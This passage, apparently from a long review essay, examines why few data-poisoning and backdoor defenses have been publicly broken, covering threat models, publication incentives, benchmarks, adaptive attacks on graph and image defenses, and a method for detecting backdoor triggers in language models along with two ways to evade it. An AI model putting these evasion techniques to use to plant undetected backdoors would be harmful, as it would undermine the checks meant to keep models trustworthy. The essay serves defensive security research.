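| Control of training | Hide the backdoor inside the network itself | The victim downloads the model or pays someone else to train it |

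Cinà and colleagues add knowledge of the test data, which they found crucial for some attacks even though earlier work hadn't mentioned it explicitly. A poison made for one photograph of a stop sign may not work on another photograph of the same sign.

The main argument for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. Carlini pointed out in the Cognitive Revolution interview that cryptographers publish their algorithms, and that people trust the AES encryption standard because the whole field has spent 20 years failing to break it. Keeping a method secret makes its flaws harder to find but doesn't remove them. Cinà and colleagues concede that an attacker with complete knowledge is often unrealistic, but consider this worst case especially useful for evaluating defenses. A defense that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

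There is also a more technical reason, particularly in poisoning, to assume that the attacker knows the defense. An attacker usually computes the poison on a surrogate model, and the poison may fail if the victim trains differently. Geiping and colleagues found their own defense extremely effective against an attacker who used an ordinary surrogate, but noted that most changes to training, including a different learning rate, would have a similar effect. A useless defense could pass such a test because it makes the surrogate inaccurate. They concluded that the attacker should retrain the surrogate with the same defense and settings. They gave the attacker the architecture, the training procedure and the defense, but not the random starting weights or the order of the data.

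Those who want more realistic limits argue that a defense can be worth having even if an all-knowing attacker could beat it. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed the FAIL model, named for the four dimensions it uses to describe attackers: the features they know about, the learning algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and their leverage, meaning which features they can change. One attacker might know the algorithm but have little of the data, and another the reverse. A defense could work against only one of them, which a single scale from ignorant to fully informed would not show.

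Surveys of practitioners give this side some support. Cinà and colleagues cite one in which poisoning was the largest concern about using machine learning in industry. But Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that researchers often give attackers information they would seldom have in practice, although every type of attack the survey considered could occur in practice.

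Hiding a published algorithm from the attacker is hard to justify, since anyone can read the paper. The random seed can reasonably stay hidden, because even test-time attackers don't know random draws in advance. They average over many draws instead, and a poisoner can likewise average over many networks, as Huang and colleagues did. It is harder to decide whether to assume the attacker has the architecture, the clean data or control of training, because that depends on the victim.

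### One defense paper's assumptions

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the 2026 paper that proposes the decoy branch, describes two attackers. The attacker in the main threat model can change the training data however he likes but knows nothing else, not even the architecture or the loss function. The defender controls training, has no additional clean data, and doesn't know whether her data is poisoned. Attacks that require control of training are out of scope.

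An appendix describes a stronger attacker, who knows the defense, the architecture and all the clean data but can't interfere once training begins. The defense's developers tried three adaptive attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10:

| What the attack tries to do | Success without the defense | Success with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poisoned images slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keep the decoy branch from learning them | 99.84% | 0.01% |
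| Make their internal representations resemble those of clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The developers explain these failures by saying that triggers optimized on one network don't work well on another with different starting weights. That is plausible, but an obvious way to improve the attacks is to optimize the triggers on many networks at once, which the paper doesn't report trying. Judging by the paper's formulas, the surrogates were also trained without the extra losses that the defense uses to separate the two branches, so they didn't match the victim's model as closely as Geiping and colleagues recommend. The attacks took only three gradient steps at a time, over ten passes through the data. The defense might still withstand a better attack, but these three are not a very demanding test.

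The defense also depends on the size of its decoy branch, which would be easier to choose for someone who could see the attack. Against WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, a decoy with two blocks of layers reduced the attack's success rate to 1.33%. With one block the rate was 81.71%, and with three it was 80.41%. The developers have a rule for choosing the size based on the structure of the main network, and it worked in most of their tests on other networks. But they also suggest adjusting the decoy when new attacks appear, and a defender who doesn't know whether her data is poisoned has no obvious way to tell when that has happened.

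### How a break falls out of scope

If an outsider breaks this defense with an attack that relies on knowing the architecture, the developers could reply that their main threat model doesn't allow it, and the outsider could answer that the appendix does. If the attack requires control of training, the developers are clearly entitled to dismiss it. The outsider might still think the result is important, because many people download models trained by others.

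Disputes over what an attacker may control have affected the record of which defenses are broken. Tan and Shokri's attack on the Spectral Signatures filter was out of scope because their attacker controlled training. Three years later, Qi and colleagues did about as well by changing only the data, which showed that the filter was weak even against attacks within its scope.

Attacks on test-time defenses were harder to dismiss as outside the threat model than attacks on poisoning defenses, because an attacker who used the model's weights and stayed within the pixel limit had usually met the conditions the developers set.

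Even so, disputes over scope can't explain most of the difference in published breaks. Of the 18 defenses included only in the broad count, nine are repair methods, and whether they count as broken depends on what the attacker may do after the repair. Counting all nine as broken would raise the narrow count from 10 to 19, still well below the thirty or more broken test-time defenses. These counts cover only published attacks, and nobody knows how many researchers abandoned an attack or never started one because they expected a reviewer to say that the attacker knew too much.

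## Who publishes breaks, and what they gain by it

Nicholas Carlini said in his Cognitive Revolution interview that the papers he co-authored had probably broken more test-time defenses than all other papers combined. His estimate covers only defenses that protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, and only the period up to about a year before the interview. He explained that he enjoys this work and does it before other people get to it, so they do less of it.

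The list of broken test-time defenses therefore depends heavily on how a few people chose to spend their time. Carlini worked on all three of the large studies from 2017 to 2020. Without him the defenses would have been just as weak but the list would be shorter, though other researchers would presumably have attacked some of them.

Published breaks of poisoning defenses are also concentrated, with two papers accounting for nine of the ten defenses in the narrow count. But nobody has done for poisoning defenses what Carlini did for test-time defenses. A single project as large and as successful as Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study would more than double the narrow count if it targeted poisoning defenses.

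Carlini has worked on poisoning too, but the projects he described in the interview were mostly about how much poison an attack needs. In one, his students and colleagues had to control about 0.1% of a language model's training data for the poisoning to survive the later training that makes the model helpful and safe. Carlini suspected that a better attack would need far less, because a model that needed a thousandth of its data to learn each fact could only know a thousand facts. Research like this can show that poisoning is a serious threat without breaking any defense.

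By the time of the interview he was also breaking fewer defenses. He recalled perhaps two papers from the previous year that set out to break specific defenses. One was his attack on Sabre, which took an hour or two. The other, on which he advised students, attacked language models designed to resist fine-tuning for harmful purposes. In 2025 attack specialists re-tested twelve defenses meant to protect language models from prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), which suggests that their effort was going into defenses of this kind.

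### What a break is worth

Carlini said that when he attacks an image-classifier defense, he goes through a long list of things he has broken before and looks for the pattern that fits. He called this engineering and said he was "not developing new science." Reusing known patterns makes the work fast, but a conference reviewer may see little in it worth publishing.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) argues that machine-learning conferences make refutations in general hard to publish, because reviewers often don't care enough about the criticized paper to mind that it is wrong. Occasionally they have ties to the paper and oppose the criticism. In one case, a researcher found that a paper had made its new training algorithm look good by comparing it with a badly tuned rival. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field wouldn't value it. *Position*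 acknowledges that some of its case rests on anecdotes and personal experience, since little peer-reviewed evidence exists.

A break also takes work after the attack succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses before publishing and offered them the adversarial examples. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Confirming a poisoning break this way would take longer, because the developers would have to retrain their models on the poisoned data.

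New attacks are easier to publish than breaks of existing defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that one new way for a system to fail is often enough for a paper. Someone who finds a way past four backdoor filters therefore gains more by presenting it as a new attack and reporting the results against the filters as evidence that it works, which is roughly what Qi and colleagues did. The same incentive may explain why attack papers often report evading a defense without calling it a break.

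Researchers who publish attacks also have little reason to test obscure defenses, because reviewers want to see an attack beat methods they have heard of. Abad and colleagues found that papers proposing backdoor defenses mostly compare them with the same few older ones, and that the newest of the five most popular dates from 2021. If attack researchers choose their targets similarly, outsiders may never have attacked most of the 183 defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

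However, these incentives don't obviously favor breaking test-time defenses over breaking poisoning defenses. A break of a single test-time defense is also hard to publish. Athalye and colleagues got their study into the main proceedings of a leading conference, but they had found a flaw common to seven defenses. Incentives could explain the gap only if they were worse for poisoning, or if some of the people who break test-time defenses cared less about these incentives. Carlini's remark that he enjoys the work is evidence that some do care less. The incentives may also be worse for poisoning, because a poisoning break usually takes more computation and invites more disputes about the threat model, but this is an inference that nobody has documented.

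### Different standards for attacks and defenses

Some researchers think the field already rewards attacks too much. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the failures of early test-time defenses made reviewers so suspicious that a new defense now has to be almost perfect. They counted 21 evasion papers on attacks and four on defenses at two major security conferences in 2023.

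Eykholt and colleagues also looked at two defenses that a leading machine-learning conference rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one called it a clever version of gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients) that was merely harder to attack. Reviewers of the other asked for adaptive attacks. Its developers had already tried some and asked how to design a better one, but got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues do not say whether either defense worked. The reviewers may well have been right to be suspicious, given how badly published defenses fared that year.

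Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers are much easier on attacks. Their example is a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee looks at a patient's record without permission and hides this from a machine-learning detector. The attacker has the detector's weights and knows some or all of the hospital's access records, which average about 82,000 a week. Even with only partial knowledge, the attacker knows 30% of them, or almost 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know roughly 140.

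Reviewers seem to be less strict about poisoning defenses than about test-time defenses, so more weak ones are probably published, which gives attackers more easy targets. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the backdoor defense papers they examined considered an adaptive attacker, compared with nearly all of the test-time defense papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences, where most of the papers appeared.

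Even 58% may overstate how much serious testing took place. Abad and colleagues also write that developers almost never test their defenses against attackers who know how the defenses work. That is hard to reconcile with their own figure unless many of the papers considered such attackers only briefly. In any case, strict reviewing probably doesn't explain why so few poisoning defenses have been publicly broken.

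No published study seems to measure how these incentives affect poisoning research. Zhang came closest by classifying the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security. He found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Attack papers outnumbered defense papers by 2.1 to 1 at security venues, but by only 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. He also examined 21 surveys and could compute a ratio for 15 of them, in which attacks outnumbered defenses by an average of 2.15 to 1.

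These figures are weak evidence about breaks of poisoning defenses, because none of the reviews or surveys is mainly about poisoning or backdoors, and Zhang's definition of an attack paper covers both new attacks and breaks of existing defenses. The figures also depend heavily on which reviews are included. One review of evasion attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers. If each paper is counted once for every review that cites it, attack papers outnumber defense papers by 1.4 to 1 with that review and by 1.1 to 1 without it.

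Citations also don't show which papers reviewers rejected and which ones researchers never submitted. To measure the incentives directly, someone would have to compare the acceptance rates of papers that break existing defenses with those of papers that propose new attacks. The conference whose rejections Eykholt and colleagues examined makes its reviews public, so part of this comparison may be possible.

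### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine-learning conferences create a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a criticism was correct and important, and the criticized paper's authors could take part in the review. The conference would also link the criticism to the original paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest such conferences, created a separate track for data sets and benchmarks after deciding that its main track gave people too little reason to publish them.

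One objection is that the most important refutations already get published, and some win awards. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this but say such papers are often harder to get past reviewers. Another worry is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions.

A refutation can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from 2025, when a team claimed that a test-time defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust. The team later found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim.

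A refutation also needs a definite claim. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. Its developers called it private without defining the term, so Carlini thought nobody could write a paper that broke it. A poisoning defense with a vague threat model is hard to refute for the same reason, and a new track wouldn't change that.

NeurIPS published *Position* among its position papers in 2025. It also seems to have come closer than any other conference to adopting the proposal, with its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, which makes an existing reproducibility challenge an official, experimental track in 2026. Breaks may not fit easily into the track, because someone who breaks a defense can often reproduce the developers' results, and then shows that a better attack gives a different result. But the call also mentions whether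 published claims generalize, which might leave room for breaks.

### Breaks that nobody counts

Developers sometimes break their own defense in the paper that introduces it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for finding the trigger phrase in a backdoored language model without running the model. The defender has the suspect model, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

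For every token k in the vocabulary, the defender calculates how strongly the changes in the weights act on that token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and x(k) is the original model's internal representation of the token at that layer. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others. The defender therefore compares σ(k) with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across the clean models:

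z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method scans the early layers and picks the word or word fragment with the highest score. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small language models.

Khilar then found two ways to defeat it. In one, the attacker leaves the early layers unchanged while planting the backdoor, then adds changes to them that look about as large as those from ordinary fine-tuning. The defense failed on all 16 models attacked this way. In eight of them, the added changes were random noise, and the backdoors still worked every time.

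In the other attack, the attacker adds the defender's own measurement to the training loss as a penalty:

L = L_task + λ · Σ ‖ΔW · x(trigger)‖²

With the penalty, training keeps the weight changes from acting strongly on the trigger. The method found both triggers in this test without the penalty, but neither at any of the four values of λ that Khilar tried. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. The test was small, with one training run per setting. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still had the highest score in some individual part of the network, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

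These results don't add to the narrow or the broad count. Khilar doesn't claim that the method withstands these attacks, so an outsider who repeated them wouldn't refute any claim. Yu and colleagues likewise published attacks that defeated their own detector. A developer who tests a defense honestly can therefore keep it off the list of broken defenses, even if it is no stronger than those on the list.

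Khilar also broke three earlier versions of the rule for choosing which layers to scan and mentions them in the paper. Most developers probably discard failed versions without reporting them. Researchers may also break a published defense and never write it up. In the interview, Carlini said it was important to show how easy attacks are because "the people who know it's easy are not going to write the papers."

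### Whether AI makes breaks cheaper

AI could reduce the labor of breaking defenses. In 2023 Carlini used a language model to help him break AI-Guardian, a test-time defense. Eykholt and colleagues report that the attackers and developers later improved the defense together. The agents in AutoAdvExBench have since broken some test-time defenses on their own, and newer systems have automated attacks on language models. All of these attacks targeted models that were already trained, so they don't show that AI agents can break poisoning defenses.

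Backdoor defenses may be reasonable targets for agents. About 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed came with code, and small image models take little compute to train. An agent could plan an attack, leave the training to run, and try again when it finished. But it would still have to get other people's code working, which was a serious obstacle for the agents in AutoAdvExBench.

Attacks that take less work might not lead to many more published breaks. If an agent can break a defense in an afternoon, reviewers may be even less inclined to treat the result as a contribution. Developers would have more to gain from the same tools, because they could find a weakness before a reviewer did. They could then fix the defense, drop it, or report the weakness themselves, as Khilar did. None of these would add to the list of broken defenses.

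## Attempts to re-test many poisoning defenses at once

At least four teams have tested many poisoning attacks or defenses under common conditions. One compared attacks, and two ran the same fixed attacks on many backdoor defenses. The fourth built a separate attack for each defense, as the evasion studies of 2018 and 2020 had done. That team studied networks that classify graph data, and all seven defenses it attacked were weaker than their developers had claimed.

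### A benchmark for attacks

By 2020 nobody could compare the success rates of different poisoning attacks, because each team had used its own networks, data and limits. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt four attacks in a common framework in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). Two of the attacks, feature collision and a successor called convex polytope, target a single photograph. Convex polytope surrounds the photograph's internal representation with those of several poisoned images. The other two attacks plant clean-label backdoors. In conditions close to those of the original papers, the four attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials.

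Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. In one test, the victim trained with stochastic gradient descent, the most common method, and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, which is also standard practice. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%. One of the backdoor attacks dropped from 69% to as low as 18% on ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the one the attack's developers had chosen. When the victim's architecture differed from the one the attacker had used, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

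Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced the feature collision attack's success rate to 7%. An attacker who poisoned a classifier to misread one photograph of a stop sign might therefore fail when a car approached the sign from another angle.

Some of the original results also came from very few tests. One backdoor attack was tested in ten trials on CIFAR-10, and the convex polytope attack was tested on only one pair of classes, ships and frogs. Some "clean-label" poison images were also badly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognizable.

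The team's own benchmark uses random targets and limits each pixel's change to 8/255. Gradient matching was the best attack on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded in only 26% of trials on average across victim architectures. Its developers had reported a 90% success rate on ResNet-18.

These results matter because stopping a fragile attack proves very little about a defense. If flipping and cropping the training images halves an attack's success rate, a defense that also halves it may be no better than flipping and cropping. But Schwarzschild and colleagues tested no defenses, and they called adaptive attacks that avoid defenses "relatively unexplored."

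### Fixed attacks on backdoor defenses

BackdoorBench, published in 2022, compares backdoor defenses under standardized settings. Abad and colleagues say it includes 12 defenses but criticize its limited range of threat models. Their own survey, from November 2025, includes a larger comparison, with more than 3,000 experiments. They tested 16 defenses (15 according to some parts of the paper) against five attacks on three image datasets, using four network architectures and poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the training data in most tests.

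The most striking results are from ImageNet, which only about 20% of the surveyed papers had used. Ten defenses produced results on it, and several others ran out of time or memory. The table gives averages across attacks and architectures with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| BadExpert | 57.3% | 76.8% |
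| CBD | 27.8% | 32.7% |
| Scale-Up | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| I-BAU | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| ABL | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| NAD | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Reback | 57.1% | 0.1% |

Without a defense, the networks' accuracy on clean images was mostly between 64% and 82%. Only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the data before training, stopped the backdoors and left the model usable. BadExpert preserved accuracy but failed to stop most of the attacks. Most of the other defenses made the model too inaccurate to use. The attack success rates for NAD and Reback are probably meaningless, because a network with 0.1% accuracy may be giving every image the same label, which will sometimes be the one the attacker chose.

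A defense can fail by ruining the model without any attack getting past it, and such a failure doesn't mean that anyone has broken the defense. Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings, many of which the developers had chosen for small images. They acknowledge that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are. NAD did well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while Metasift cut accuracy there to about 12%. To a large extent, the experiments measured how well the default settings carried over from one data set to another.

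Some of the attacks were also weak tests. Two of the five, AdvDoor and Narcissus, succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet even without a defense, so the ImageNet comparison depends on the other three. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that can poison only images of the attacker's chosen class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so poisoning every image in one of them affects only about 0.1% of the data.

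Abad and colleagues re-evaluated defenses against five attacks dating from 2017 to 2023. None was built for the particular defense it faced, although the paper's introduction calls the attacks adaptive. The experiments can expose a defense that fails against known attacks, but they can't show that Metasift would work against an attacker who had studied it.

Fixed attacks can still expose a detector's weakness if they are made less conspicuous. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested existing detectors on models trained with about as little poison as the backdoor needed. UNICORN's developers had reported 95% detection of a standard backdoor with 5% poison. With 0.1% poison, it detected 54% and cleared only 52% of models that had no backdoor, which is little better than guessing. Another detector, BTI-DBF,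 fell from a reported 100% to 72%, at a threshold that also flagged every clean model. Yang and colleagues had a stake in these results because they were proposing improvements to older detectors, and they tested only ten backdoored models per attack. But attackers can use less poison, and a developer who tests only at 5% will miss this weakness.

### Adaptive attacks on seven graph defenses

A graph neural network classifies items using the links between them. In a collection of scientific papers, for example, each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and the network predicts a paper's topic from its words and the papers it is linked to. An attacker can cause mistakes by adding or deleting edges, either before training (poisoning) or afterward (evasion).

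In 2022 Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defenses against such attacks and sorted them into categories. Before running any experiments, they chose seven defenses, usually the most cited, that covered most of the categories. They left out adversarial training and similar methods, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. They then designed attacks for each defense and reported all the results. They also adjusted the defenses' settings to make them stronger, because many did poorly with the settings their developers had supplied.

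Some of the defenses were easy to get around. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common, because earlier attackers tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this can restrict the search to edges the filter will keep. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first working attack in about half an hour.

SVD-GCN took them three days. It replaces the graph's table of edges, A, with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns, which removes most of the edges an ordinary attacker would add. The gradient through this step is too unstable to follow. The team therefore replaced it with an approximation,

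LRA(A + δ) ≈ LRA(A) + δ ∘ W(A)

where LRA is the simplification, δ is the attacker's set of changes, and ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The weights W(A) estimate how much of each changed edge will survive. The attacker can now follow a gradient toward edges that do damage and also get past the filter. As with BPDA, the attack uses the approximation only to find the changes, then tests them on the complete defense.

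For poisoning, the team also had to account for training. Attacks that used gradients computed through the whole training run almost always worked better than reusing the graphs from their evasion attacks. Computing them was practical because the networks and data sets were small, and most of the experiments took only a few hours to reproduce.

The study tested the same seven defenses against both poisoning and evasion, which makes it unusually useful for comparing the two. The table gives results on the Cora ML data set for attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The score summarizes accuracy as the attacker changes more edges. A score of 0 means the network did no better than one that ignores the graph, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The "standard" attacks were built for an undefended network.

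| Defense | Poisoning, standard attack | Poisoning, adaptive attack | Evasion, standard attack | Evasion, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
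| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Every defense beat the undefended network against the standard attacks, but hardly any did against the adaptive attacks. The seven defenses in the table scored on average about 44% lower under adaptive attacks than under standard ones for poisoning, and 43% lower for evasion. Mujkanovic and colleagues report an average drop of 40% across all their settings, which also include attacks on individual nodes.

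The poisoning defenses therefore held up no better than the test-time defenses. If anything, they did worse, because Soft-Median-GDC kept a clear advantage over the undefended network under evasion (0.29 against 0.21) but none under poisoning. Geisler, one of the study's two lead authors, had helped develop Soft-Median-GDC, so the team was at least willing to attack its own work.

Mujkanovic and colleagues committed in advance to testing seven defenses, and all seven lost a large part of their claimed robustness. Most papers that broke poisoning defenses instead selected their targets after the attacks had worked.

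Graph poisoning is easier than image poisoning in one important respect, though. The attacker's problem is

max over Ã of L(f(Ã, θ\*), y), where θ\* = argmin over θ of L(f(Ã, θ), y)

and the altered graph Ã appears in both parts. The network learns from the altered graph and then uses the same graph to make its predictions. Someone who poisons photographs has no such second chance, because the victim's test images are untouched unless he adds a trigger. This probably explains why even the undefended network did worse under poisoning than under evasion. The attackers also knew the model and all of the data, which is more than many poisoners could expect to know.

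According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, six of the seven defenses were developed with poisoning in mind, and four with evasion in mind. Adding the six would raise the narrow count of broken poisoning defenses from 10 to as many as 16. The exact number depends on whether the original threat models allowed for such a well-informed attacker and whether small remaining gains count as protection. The list of broken test-time defenses would grow by up to four.

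### What developers count as an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that teams proposing graph defenses had rarely tested them adaptively. Two of the seven teams in their set had done so, and in both cases later attacks did more damage than the team's own. Backdoor researchers test adaptively more often, 58% of the time by Abad and colleagues' count, but some of those tests may have been weak. A few recent papers show how an adaptive test can be too weak.

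Yang and colleagues tested their backdoor detector twice, once with an adaptive attack that Qi and colleagues had built to defeat filters on training data. For each class, the detector searches for an input that the model assigns to that class with great confidence even though the input has none of the class's normal features. Qi's blended-trigger attack is a reasonable choice because it makes poisoned and clean images look alike inside the network, but nobody designed it to mislead this search.

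They did design their second attack for the detector. They used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog," so that the trigger would share the class's normal features. At the strongest setting, images with the trigger resembled real dogs almost as closely as real dogs resembled each other, by the detector's measure (0.64 against 0.67). The detector still caught 90% of the backdoored models. This is better evidence than the reused attack provides. However, the team chose the trigger by hand and tried only one target class. An attacker could instead optimize a trigger against the detector's score on surrogate models.

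Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, tested their detector with a short optimization and then changed the detector when the attack worked. DEFUSE protects image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. An image generator G tries to redraw the picture x from the encoder's output f(x), and a second, trusted encoder φ compares the two pictures:

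s(x) = cos( φ(x), φ(G(f(x))) )

If the attacker's target is "banana," a photograph of a dog that contains the trigger will produce numbers that suggest a banana. The redrawn picture then looks nothing like the dog, and the low score reveals the backdoor.

For the adaptive attack, Chen and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on the triggered photograph to raise s(x), changing no pixel by more than 16/255. This reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.78. (AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random backdoored picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When they then added random noise to the altered pictures, the AUROC rose to 0.90. Their section on adaptive attacks describes no further attempt against the version with noise, yet they conclude that DEFUSE withstands adaptive attackers who know everything about it.

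Every part of this test resembles a mistake from the evasion literature. Developers of evasion defenses also stopped PGD after about 20 steps, relied on gradients through long loops (the generator here takes about 30 steps), and added noise that an attacker could average over. These similarities don't prove that DEFUSE would fail, but they suggest an obvious next attack.

The decoy-branch defense from 2026 had a similar weakness, since its developers optimized their poisons only three gradient steps at a time. Poisoning papers thus have much the same faults that Tramèr and colleagues found in evasion papers in 2020: attacks borrowed from other work, searches that stop early, and too little effort to find out why an attack failed. Outsiders exposed those faults in the evasion papers with better attacks, but they seldom re-test poisoning defenses this way.

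Some developers are more forthcoming, as Yu and colleagues and Khilar were. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images. The filter looks for signs that a group of examples is pushing the model toward the same wrong association, such as a phrase repeated across unrelated pictures. Across 19 attack setups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In their adaptive tests, Li and colleagues assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the filter, and they state in the abstract that the filter sometimes failed to detect the poison.

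### Obstacles to a mass re-evaluation

No one has found a flaw in poisoning defenses as widely shared as obfuscated gradients were among test-time defenses. Qi and colleagues came closest by defeating four filters that shared an assumption, but their attack provides little evidence about the many defenses that inspect a finished model.

Even among the graph defenses, different weaknesses required different attacks. The most effective changes against SVD-GCN connected nodes to others that already had many edges, while three other defenses were unusually vulnerable to deleted edges. The graphs that defeated SVD-GCN hardly affected the other defenses, which all scored about 0.5.

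The lack of a common flaw slows a re-evaluation but doesn't prevent it. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke shared no single flaw either. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that fixes to an attack on one defense often helped against the next, even when the defense was complicated. One such defense, ProGNN, learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains. To break it, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to drop a slow part of the training from their simulation, train several surrogate networks with different random seeds, restart the search repeatedly, and begin from a graph that had already worked against an undefended network.

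Threat models are a bigger obstacle, because claims for poisoning defenses don't share a common form as most claims for test-time defenses did. Abad and colleagues had to run each defense under its own assumptions, and they say that their experiments follow no particular threat model. Some of the defenders they studied have clean training data, some need examples of the poison, and others need additional trained models. A team re-testing 20 defenses would have to decide what the attacker and the defender may know and control for each one, and justify each decision to the developers.

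The share of poisoned data doesn't provide a common scale for comparing results either. Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and the attacks' success rates changed with no consistent pattern. A defense that works against 1% poison in a small training set may face a much stronger or weaker attack at 1% in a larger one.

The field also has no standard strong attack to start from, as PGD is for evasion. Developers most often use BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't rank the attacks in their benchmark because the best one depended on how the victim trained. When a poisoning attack fails, a researcher therefore has to find out whether the defense stopped it or it would have failed anyway.

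For graphs, one set of poisoned data came fairly close to being a standard attack. The graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues poisoned to defeat ProGNN reduced the scores of all seven defenses and the undefended network to between 0.10 and 0.15. The team released its altered graphs as a minimum test for new defenses. But SVD-GCN would have partly passed that test without the graphs made specifically to defeat it, which lowered its score from 0.14 to 0.02.

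Poisoned photographs would probably make a weaker shared test, since they often stop working when the victim's network changes. Each new defense would also need new training runs. Abad and colleagues ran fixed attacks on about 15 defenses. Their successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, and the project used up a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. They suggest that the field maintain a public leaderboard so that researchers don't have to repeat such runs. A leaderboard of fixed attacks would save computing time, but someone would still have to build an adaptive attack for each defense on it.

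## Whether some poisoning defenses are sturdier

If poisoning defenses are sturdier than test-time defenses, they should survive a larger share of serious attacks. There are good reasons to expect this. A self-driving car has to classify the stop sign in front of it even if someone has tampered with it, but the car's maker can throw away a suspicious training photograph and lose almost nothing. The poisoner also has to guess how the victim will train, and a wrong guess often ruins the attack, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found in 2020. And if the car maker discovers a backdoor in the model before release, it can train a new one on better data.

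### Backdoors that must be both hidden and durable

A backdoor is most useful to an attacker if the defender neither detects nor removes it. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that researchers underestimate defenses by testing detection and removal separately. Adding more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

They built a repair method and a detector, both for a defender who has a small set of images she trusts. To repair a model with weights θ̃, she copies it and trains the copy's weights θ to minimize

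L(θ) + λ₁ · S(θ̃, θ) + λ₂ · ‖θ̃ − θ‖

The first term is the copy's error on the trusted images. S is large if the copy's internal representations of the classes are still similar to the original's, and the last term keeps the two sets of weights close. The copy has to keep classifying clean images correctly while its representations change, but nothing in the training preserves its response to the trigger. To detect a backdoor, the defender searches for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired copy. A pattern that fools both is probably an ordinary evasion attack, which often misleads Neural Cleanse.

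On CIFAR-10, an attack using five mislabeled images with a small patch succeeded 69% of the time, and the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 20 such images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and the detector's AUROC was 0.80. On ImageNet, an attack using 4,000 images succeeded 93% of the time, but the detector's AUROC was 0.96. The repair method lowered the success rates of all six tested attacks to 4% or less on CIFAR-10, using 500 trusted images, and to 5% or less on ImageNet, using about 31,000. It lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Qi and colleagues had used two of the six attacks to defeat four filters.

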